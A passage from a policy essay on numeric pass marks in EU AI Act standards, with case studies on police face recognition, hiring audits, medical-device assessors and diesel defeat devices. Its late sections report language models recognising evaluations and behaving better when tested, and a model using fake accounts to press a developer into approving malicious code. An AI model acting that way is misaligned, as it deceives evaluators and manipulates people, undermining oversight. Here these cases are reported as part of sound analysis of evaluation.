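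If choosing *r* amounts to making policy, leaving it to JTC 21 looks like the kind of delegation that *Meroni* forbids. The usual defence is that nothing has been delegated, because standards are voluntary and the Commission decides whether to cite them in the Official Journal. Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the Court, took a similar view in 2023, treating the standards bodies as preparing harmonised standards and the Commission as adopting them.

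The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it checks whether a standard followed the proper procedure and fits the law, but is "not empowered to interfere" in the technical content beyond that. If a threshold such as 90% is technical content, then the Commission can't replace it with 95%, but if it is a policy choice, JTC 21 arguably shouldn't have made it. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard because it considers 90% inappropriate, but it would then need its own view of what level is appropriate.

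The Court strengthened the legal status of standards in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14). A youth centre in Dublin had cracked after an Irish builder used stone from Irish Asphalt, and the contract dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone. In 2016, the Court held that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards with published references form part of EU law. It relied on the Commission's control over the standards process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. A pass mark in a cited AI standard would therefore be part of EU law rather than just professional advice, even though a provider could comply another way.

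Elected politicians have some control after a harmonised standard is cited. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object if the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Gornet and Maxwell are right that this gives neither the member states nor the Parliament a veto.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that were normally sold. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, partly because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. The ruling left the standards bodies' copyright in place, but it would make it hard to keep a pass mark in a cited standard behind a paywall.

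The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants from the discussions that produce a numeric threshold. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites its reference, and that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the standards bodies commercially. On this reasoning, the public gained a right to see the quality management standard when the Commission cited it in October 2026. Anyone can comment on the later drafts during the public enquiry, but they won't learn who argued for a figure or what the alternatives were.

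### Who takes part in JTC 21

The figures on membership don't show clearly whether industry dominates. In 2023, Galvagna reported that most experts in the committee were company employees. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee.

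Outsiders would find this difficult to check. The results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, where the list of experts gives only the national body that appointed each one. Those classed as independent experts may also include consultants who work for AI companies, so Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wanted consultants to name their clients.

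A head count is also a poor measure of influence. Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented trade unions in JTC 21, told Galvagna that each standard takes two to ten hours of work a month, and that a standard in a new field can take about five years to complete. An organisation following five standards at their busiest stage would need more than a full working week every month.

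Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC reported that some national standards bodies disregarded contributions from consumer groups that had missed meetings and lost their good standing. Giovannini also asked a coalition of fifteen civil society groups working on AI how to reword ambiguous requirements, but received no suggestions. Galvagna could find only a few people to interview, so these accounts are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

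Representation has improved in some ways. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, though this has to cover standards on every subject. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group responsible for the risk management standard. This gives small firms a voice against large ones, but small providers have the same reason to prefer a lenient threshold.

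The rush to finish the standards may have made participation harder again. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to complete six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that many specialists objected strongly and that critics thought the move broke the bodies' own rules. Choosing people who are already active is a sensible way to save time, but it favours organisations that could afford to take part earlier.

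### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was not ensuring a transparent and accountable process. It asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which would mean publishing experts' affiliations and meeting minutes and ensuring a better balance of interests.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission rejected the comparison between its expert groups and JTC 21. It argued that expert group members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that a similar rule would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge from JTC 21. This is a good argument against excluding companies but a poor one against publishing affiliations, because a company's engineers can contribute just as much when the public knows who employs them. The Commission added that it would have to assess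 how publication would affect the standards bodies' business model.

CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to the bodies involved, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, and mentioned a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent.

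The inquiry ended in November 2026 with the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which found no maladministration. The Ombudsman credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with conducting a meaningful review of the substance of standards before approving them, and noted its efforts to involve civil society. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

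The Commission's involvement weakens the claim that private bodies write the standards without public supervision. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, without voting or drafting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. For the final review, the Commission plans to use a checklist to assess whether a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and has reproducible tests.

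A standard that lets each provider decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable seems unlikely to meet the first of those criteria. The Commission replied that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. If it rejected a standard for not specifying a level of accuracy, it might have to choose the level itself.

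## Whether providers who choose their own thresholds will choose low ones

If neither the Commission nor the standards bodies set a level of accuracy, each provider will choose its own acceptance threshold. Critics expect competition to push these thresholds down, while supporters of provider choice expect liability and reputation to keep them up. No data exist yet on the thresholds providers choose under the AI Act, because its requirements for high-risk systems have not started to apply. The nearest evidence comes from police forces, employers and medical device makers.

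### How competition could lower a threshold

Take again the two companies with skin cancer apps for home use, the first of which requires 95% sensitivity and the second 90%. The argument that the first company will end up copying the second has four steps, and each needs a condition to hold:

1. Customers can't tell which app is safer. This requires that they have no comparable test results.
2. The stricter threshold costs the first company time and sales. This requires that it can't reach 95% cheaply, for instance because it needs thousands more photographs, or has to lower its decision threshold and annoy customers with false alarms.
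3. The second company launches earlier or charges less, and the first loses customers until it relaxes its own threshold. This requires that customers care about price or convenience, and that no legal minimum stops the second company.
4. Where a notified body has to approve the app, companies take their business to lenient ones, and strict ones lose fees. This requires that companies can choose their assessor and find out which ones are lenient, and that nobody punishes an assessor for leniency.

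The AI Act weakens the first condition, because providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. A clinic could compare two products if both companies used the same metric on similar patients, but a person worried about a mole probably won't make that comparison. The fourth step doesn't apply to most Annex III systems. Recruitment software, for example, has no outside assessor before sale, so the first three steps would be enough to lower its thresholds.

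The argument also doesn't imply that every threshold will fall. A clinic notices false alarms quickly, because healthy patients fill its appointments, but a missed melanoma may only be discovered a year later at another hospital. Competition could therefore improve the app's specificity while reducing its sensitivity. The thresholds at risk are those for errors that the buyer doesn't notice or pay for.

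### What could push thresholds up

Liability is one pressure on providers to set stricter thresholds. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. A patient injured by a defective app will have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. This gives the skin cancer company a reason to be strict. Providers of recruitment software face much less pressure from the directive, because it covers harm such as injury and damaged property, not discrimination or the loss of a job opportunity.

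Buyers with high standards can also discourage providers from setting low thresholds. Health programmes already compare tuberculosis software with the World Health Organization's minimum, and a hospital can insist on a trial with its own patients. This works when the buyer wants roughly what the affected person wants.

Supporters' favourite example is Euro NCAP, a programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings for their safety. Its frontal test was at 64 km/h, compared with 56 km/h in the EU's legal test. In the first results, in February 1997, the Rover 100 got one star out of four, and Rover stopped making it within a year. The Volvo S40 earned four stars in July 1997, after manufacturers had complained that no car could.

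The ratings also seem to reflect real differences in safety. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall compared them with injuries in Swedish crashes in 2010, and found that the risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 32 percentage points. It is harder to show that the ratings caused cars to improve, because the EU's own crash tests became compulsory for new models in 1998 and may also have led to improvements. The Volvo S40 was already on sale before Euro NCAP published anything, so its four stars show that the manufacturers' complaint was wrong but don't show that the ratings made Volvo build a safer car.

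Three features probably helped Euro NCAP influence manufacturers. Every car in a class faces the same test, an independent body publishes bad results as well as good ones, and the buyer usually rides in the car. A rating for skin cancer apps could copy all three. A rating for recruitment software would lack the third, because the employer would read the rating but the applicant would suffer from the errors.

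### British police and custody photographs

British police relaxed a threshold soon after a stricter setting gave them fewer results. The threshold was a decision threshold chosen by the software's users, not an acceptance threshold chosen by its provider, so the case is only indirect evidence about conformity assessment.

The police use Cognitec's face recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

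The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. A false positive here is a search for someone outside the database that returns at least one candidate.

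| Decision threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

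The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* gives the police's threshold an over 99% chance of finding the right person, which in the laboratory's results corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower. If the threshold is about 0.80, a search for a Black woman who isn't in the test database would return a wrong candidate about 1 time in 10, and more often if the threshold is lower. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so its false positive rates may be quite different.

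It is unclear how much useful information the police lost at the higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month means about 10,500 fewer. Many of those matches may have been wrong, since the laboratory still found 92% of people at 0.90. However, most of the laboratory's photographs were sharp, while police often have to use poor security camera images, which may give even a correct match a low score. To justify either setting, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. It could also have considered 0.85, which in the test cut false positives for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and lost fewer than 2 of every 100 correct matches.

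The police benefit from extra leads, while the people in the custody photographs bear the risk of a false match. Officers must check each match and look for other evidence, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design". Police inspectors later found that some investigators didn't know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

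Outside scrutiny came late. A minister said in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) that the Home Office first learned of the findings in March 2024 and ministers in October 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). According to another answer in *Police*, one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it.

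No rival was taking business from the police, so the case is weak evidence about competition. It does support the narrower claim that an organisation may relax a strict threshold when it gains from doing so, other people bear the errors, and outsiders can't see the setting. The police were also a demanding buyer, but they demanded more leads. They were using version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec told *Biometric Update* that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

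Live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, provides a small contrast. The government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists a threshold of 0.64 for each operation at the port of Holyhead. ID Tech Wire reports that the National Physical Laboratory, in an earlier test of a live system called NeoFace, found no false positives at 0.64 and a racial imbalance at 0.58 and below. If Holyhead used the same software, its operators chose a cautious setting. One reason may be that the setting is public. Another may be that the operators see their mistakes themselves, because a false alert leads staff to stop an innocent traveller on the spot.

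The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm for the custody database, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also sets out plans for an independent body with powers to enforce standards. So the bias did eventually lead to pressure for improvement, but more than a year after the police had returned to the old setting.

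### Hiring audits without a pass mark

New York City has tried to improve hiring software mainly through publicity. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. The main metric is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

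For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the hiring tools. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and the rest have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers theirs, because a tool is exempt if the employer gives its score little enough weight. Outsiders can't check how much weight an employer gives the score.

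Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives applicants evidence for a discrimination case, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

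*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from a larger collection of 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though this figure is not directly comparable with the 9 out of 386 because each audit contains many ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being assessed, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8, and under a milder assumption 28% could. Some audits had little to do with real hiring, including one that used randomly generated scores.

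City officials did little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and found it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

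Publicity still had some effect. Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools although nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). But *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it had stopped using them only for jobs in New York, which did not help its applicants elsewhere.

The New York law did not require employers to choose a threshold, so this case can't show that they choose low ones. The problems were missing audits, unreliable data and weak enforcement. The case is a better test of whether published results will keep providers honest. Euro NCAP could embarrass Rover because Rover could not withhold its one-star rating. An employer in New York can leave a bad result unpublished and probably not get caught.

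### Notified bodies competing for clients

The fear that assessors will compete by being lenient comes largely from experience with medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never had the implants inspected or examined the business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

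The PIP case is poor evidence about thresholds, though it is often cited as proof that manufacturers can't be trusted to set their own standards. The company deceived its assessor about the material, so a stricter acceptance threshold would not have protected anyone. The failure was fraud combined with weak checking. In a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the old rules placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act if they had evidence of a problem.

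An undercover investigation in 2012 bears more directly on the fourth step of the argument. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and a metal hip implant, and asked notified bodies to approve the implant. They modelled it on a real one that had been withdrawn after harming patients, and still found a notified body that was prepared to approve it. A manufacturer only needs one lenient assessor, so this was a serious weakness even if most others would have refused. But the reporters were looking for a weak assessor, not taking a representative sample, and their investigation can't show whether competition for fees caused the leniency.

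Better evidence on fees comes from pollution auditing. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the rechecking may have contributed as much to the improvement as the change in payment.

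EU law moved partly in this direction after the scandals. From 2013, joint teams from the Commission and several member states began examining notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then required unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. It also barred manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and made them disclose earlier applications that they had withdrawn or another body had refused. For some high-risk implants, an independent expert panel can now comment on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

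Manufacturers still choose and pay their assessor. But the stricter rules led some notified bodies to leave the market, and manufacturers had to queue for the rest. An assessor with a waiting list has less reason to be lenient. The same may be true for AI at first, because few notified bodies will have the necessary expertise.

The AI Act has some similar safeguards. A provider must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse. Neither rule stops a provider from informally asking several notified bodies, before applying, whether 90% sensitivity is likely to be enough.

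### What data would settle the question

None of these cases involves a company that set its own acceptance threshold and lowered it because a competitor had a laxer one. The police case involves leniency, but by a public body with no competitors. In New York, the main problems were non-compliance and weak enforcement, and with medical devices they were fraud and weak checking. These problems need different remedies. A legal minimum of 95% would help against a company that openly chooses 90%, but not against a company that never publishes its test or an assessor that doesn't look at the product.

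The evidence therefore doesn't justify a confident prediction that providers will choose low thresholds, but it gives reasons to expect low ones where the provider's customers don't suffer from the errors and nobody else can see the figure. Recruitment and welfare software fit that description better than skin cancer apps.

A public register of declared thresholds would make it possible to test whether providers choose low ones. For each version of a system, it would need to record the acceptance threshold, the date the provider set it, the metric, the measured result, the kind of people in the test, and any notified body involved. The Act's database of Annex III systems will provide part of this, because providers have to upload their instructions for use, which state the system's accuracy. But the public won't see the instructions for systems used in policing and migration, and the acceptance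 threshold will normally stay in the provider's technical documentation, which only assessors and authorities can read.

With such a register, researchers could test both views by following products with the same purpose over several years. Critics would expect thresholds to fall, or at least lag behind what the technology can achieve, as more competitors enter a market. They would also expect laxer thresholds where errors don't harm the buyers, and would expect providers to tend to move from strict notified bodies to lenient ones. Supporters would expect thresholds to rise as products improve, especially after an accident or a lawsuit.

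Biometric systems would allow a further comparison, because some of their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body. If those who chose internal control had laxer thresholds for the same use, that would suggest outside assessment matters. But careful companies might also be more likely to choose a notified body. Assigning some providers to notified bodies at random, as in Gujarat, would avoid this problem.

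Researchers would also have to buy and test some of the systems, as Klonoff and colleagues did with glucose meters, because a register only shows what providers declare. A company could declare that its app must find at least 95% of melanomas and then sell one that finds 85%.

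## Whether a published threshold becomes a target

A skin cancer app can find 95% of melanomas in a fairly conducted test but only 85% in use, because it works better on the test photographs than on those taken with customers' phones. Critics of numeric thresholds expect such gaps to become common once a threshold is official, because every company then has a reason to meet it as cheaply as possible.

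### Goodhart's law and four ways to reach a number

This worry is based on Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

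For a pass mark, this can happen in at least four ways:

- **Tuning the product to the test.** The company trains its app on photographs from the same hospital and camera as the test set. The app does well there and worse everywhere else. This can happen without any intent to cheat.
- **Recognising the test.** The product detects that somebody is testing it and behaves better than usual.
- **Stopping at the mark.** The company could reach 97% with a few more months of work, but it stops at 95% because a higher result earns nothing.
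- **Choosing after seeing the results.** The company runs several tests, or calculates several metrics, and reports whichever one passes.

Letting providers set their own thresholds does not avoid the problem described by Goodhart's law, which supporters of this approach sometimes cite against a common number. A provider can still choose its evidence after the fact, and more easily, because it controls both the test and the threshold. Suppose a company requires its app to detect 90% of melanomas and tests it on 100 melanomas from each of four clinics. The app finds 93, 88, 91 and 84 of them, or 89% overall, and fails. The company then notices that the last clinic used an old camera and excludes that clinic's results, which raises the detection rate to 90.7%, and the app passes.

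Excluding old cameras from the test sample might be justified if the instructions for use rule them out. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to define its metrics and thresholds in advance, but the paragraph on testing doesn't mention the sample. A public rule that specified the sample would make it harder to exclude those cameras. Under a provider's own rule, an assessor would have to find a dated test plan and compare it with the report to check for the exclusion.

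### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

The best-documented case of a gamed threshold comes from cars. For years the EU limited the nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust, which damage people's lungs, and checked the limit only in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the limits with measurements from real roads:

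| Standard | Applied to new models from | Limit (mg/km) | Approximate average on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 250 | 800 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 180 | 800 |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 80 | 600 |

The limit fell by 84%, but emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. A typical early Euro 6 diesel emitted around seven times the limit.

About 11 million Volkswagen cars worldwide had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full exhaust treatment. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. On the road, the software ran the treatment at a lower level, and some cars in the United States emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The software came to light because researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on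 ordinary roads.

Other manufacturers used methods that were harder to classify. Some engines reduced their exhaust treatment in cool weather, which the laboratory test did not detect because it was run at room temperature. The manufacturers argued that the reduction protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that reduced the treatment outside 15 to 33°C was a prohibited defeat device, because much of Europe is below 15°C for much of the year.

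From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. The road limit was at first 168 mg/km, more than double the laboratory limit of 80, and it fell to 114 mg/km for new models in 2020. Independent measurements found that the later diesels were far cleaner than the early Euro 6 cars, and many stayed below 80 mg/km on the road. The laboratory limit was the same for both groups, so the improvement came from changing the test. Road tests also restrict the driving conditions, including the temperature and how hard the driver accelerates, so a manufacturer could still tune a car to stay clean only under those conditions.

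### Official and real fuel consumption

The ICCT compared official fuel consumption figures with drivers' own fuel records and found that real consumption exceeded the official figure by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Manufacturers could lower the official figures without secret software by testing cars with favourable tyres and at a favourable temperature, and the rules let them declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

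The official average for new cars in the EU, measured in laboratory tests, fell 30% between 2001 and 2017, from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre to about 119. Emissions on the road were about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017, so they fell only about 10%, from 184 grams to 165. Roughly two thirds of the official improvement therefore appeared only in laboratory tests.

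The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. Among German drivers, the gap under the new test was about 8% for cars from 2018, but the ICCT found that it had grown to 14% by 2022. That is much smaller than before, though it suggests that manufacturers were learning to do well in this test too. (Meters on board the cars give a higher figure. The Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official values.)

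### Car models just past the cut-off

Manufacturers can also respond to a cut-off by making a small, genuine improvement that is just enough to meet it. The United States taxes new cars with high fuel consumption. A manufacturer owes $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. If companies ignored the cut-off, about as many models would fall just below it as just above. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found evidence that manufacturers fine-tuned their ratings to land just on the favourable side.

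They found the same pattern in fuel economy labels on new cars, where rounding can turn a small difference into a whole mile per gallon. No tax depends on that rounding, so a more attractive label was apparently enough of an incentive.

This is a milder problem than a defeat device. A car that moves from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon may really use slightly less fuel, perhaps because of different tyres. But the engineers who worked on that gain could have achieved more on a model further from any cut-off.

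If a threshold varies with the type of product, providers can also change the product or its description to qualify for an easier one. Japan allowed heavier cars to use more fuel, with the allowance rising in steps. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated that manufacturers responded by making about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg, to qualify for an easier target, even though added weight increases fuel use. The provider of a skin cancer app could similarly describe its product as a tool for dermatologists if that category had a lower pass mark than apps for home use.

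### Hiring tools and the four-fifths rule

The closest parallel in AI is the four-fifths rule for hiring, which US agencies set out in 1978. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and software advances 60 men (30%) and 42 women (21%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.7, below the 0.8 that the agencies generally accepted. The employer has several ways to raise it:

| Change | Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio |
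|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (30%) | 42 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Advance 6 more women | 60 (30%) | 48 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Advance 8 fewer men | 52 (26%) | 42 (21%) | 0.81 |
| Reject very few people at this stage | 190 (95%) | 160 (80%) | 0.84 |

Only the first of these changes does what the rule's supporters presumably want. Rejecting eight more men doesn't help any women. The last row has the best ratio, but the software rejects 40 women and 10 men, so a woman is four times as likely as a man to be rejected. The employer can then do most of its selection at a later stage that nobody measures.

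Some vendors build their products to meet a published threshold. In 2020 Manish Raghavan and colleagues examined the public statements of 18 companies that sell algorithmic hiring assessments, and found several that tested their models against the four-fifths rule and altered those that failed. One of them, pymetrics, had candidates play short games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. It released a model only if it passed the rule on a reference group whose sex and ethnicity pymetrics knew. Auditors paid by pymetrics confirmed in 2021 that the process worked as described.

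Adjusting a model to meet the threshold is tuning to the test, but the rule was meant to encourage it. A model whose score rises from 0.7 to 0.85 after the adjustment is probably fairer, even if the company was aiming for the threshold. The risk is that a particular employer's applicants differ from the reference group. An annual audit with real applicants, as New York's Local Law 144 requires, could detect such a difference if the data were complete.

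The four-fifths rule has lost much of its force in federal enforcement. It was always a rule of thumb, and the 1978 guidelines warned that smaller differences could matter and larger ones could be due to chance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral criteria with unequal effects, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later stopped pursuing complaints based only on such effects. Applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, which the order couldn't change. In 2026 employers have reason to watch the ratio mainly because of private lawsuits and state or city laws.

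### Benchmarks for language models

Language models are trained on text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. The training data may therefore include a benchmark's questions, or even its answers, which researchers call contamination.

In 2025 Shanchao Liang and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorized material in SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. They gave models a description of each fault, but not the software, and asked which file contained the fault. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks, but no model exceeded 53% on software from outside the benchmark. The models most likely remembered some of the software, although well-known projects may also be easier to guess about. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using a popular version of the benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce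 the original human solutions to some of its tasks.

Selective reporting can distort results even when the questions are new. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, luck alone should put the best result about two standard errors above the true level. The effect would be just as large in conformity assessment. The software with a true sensitivity of 87% had a 55% chance of reaching 90% at least once in three tests, and it would almost certainly do so in 27.

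Meta also supplied the ranking with a version of Llama 4 optimised for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version later came 32nd. This required no hidden software, because Meta had released a different version from the one tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a laboratory test, but a capable language model can recognise a test without such instructions, because test scenarios often look artificial. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical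 report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not change its behaviour, so the 96% doesn't show how far the results were distorted. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring this by examining the model's internal workings. It found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Without this, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good result.

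A small experiment suggests one way to find out whether a published threshold becomes a target. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without the sentence and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task used for comparison. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one trap, and its author calls it very tentative, but the difference for Fable 5.2 is large.

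The people who run the tests can disagree about what a good result means. In another AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated.

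An image classifier that scores moles is unlikely to behave differently under test, because it doesn't reason about whether it is being tested, but recruitment software built on a language model might. A common bias test submits two CVs that are identical except for the names, and a model might recognise this as a test. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple hiring tests, but that interview rates differed between groups by up to 12% once they added realistic details about the company and the vacancy. The models may not have recognised the simple tests as tests, but an assessor who used only those tests would still have passed software that treated groups differently in realistic conditions.

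### The dispute over perplexity

A current dispute among AI developers concerns a measure that has been reliable partly because nobody had a reason to distort it. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* positions:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The expression inside exp is the loss. Developers track it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

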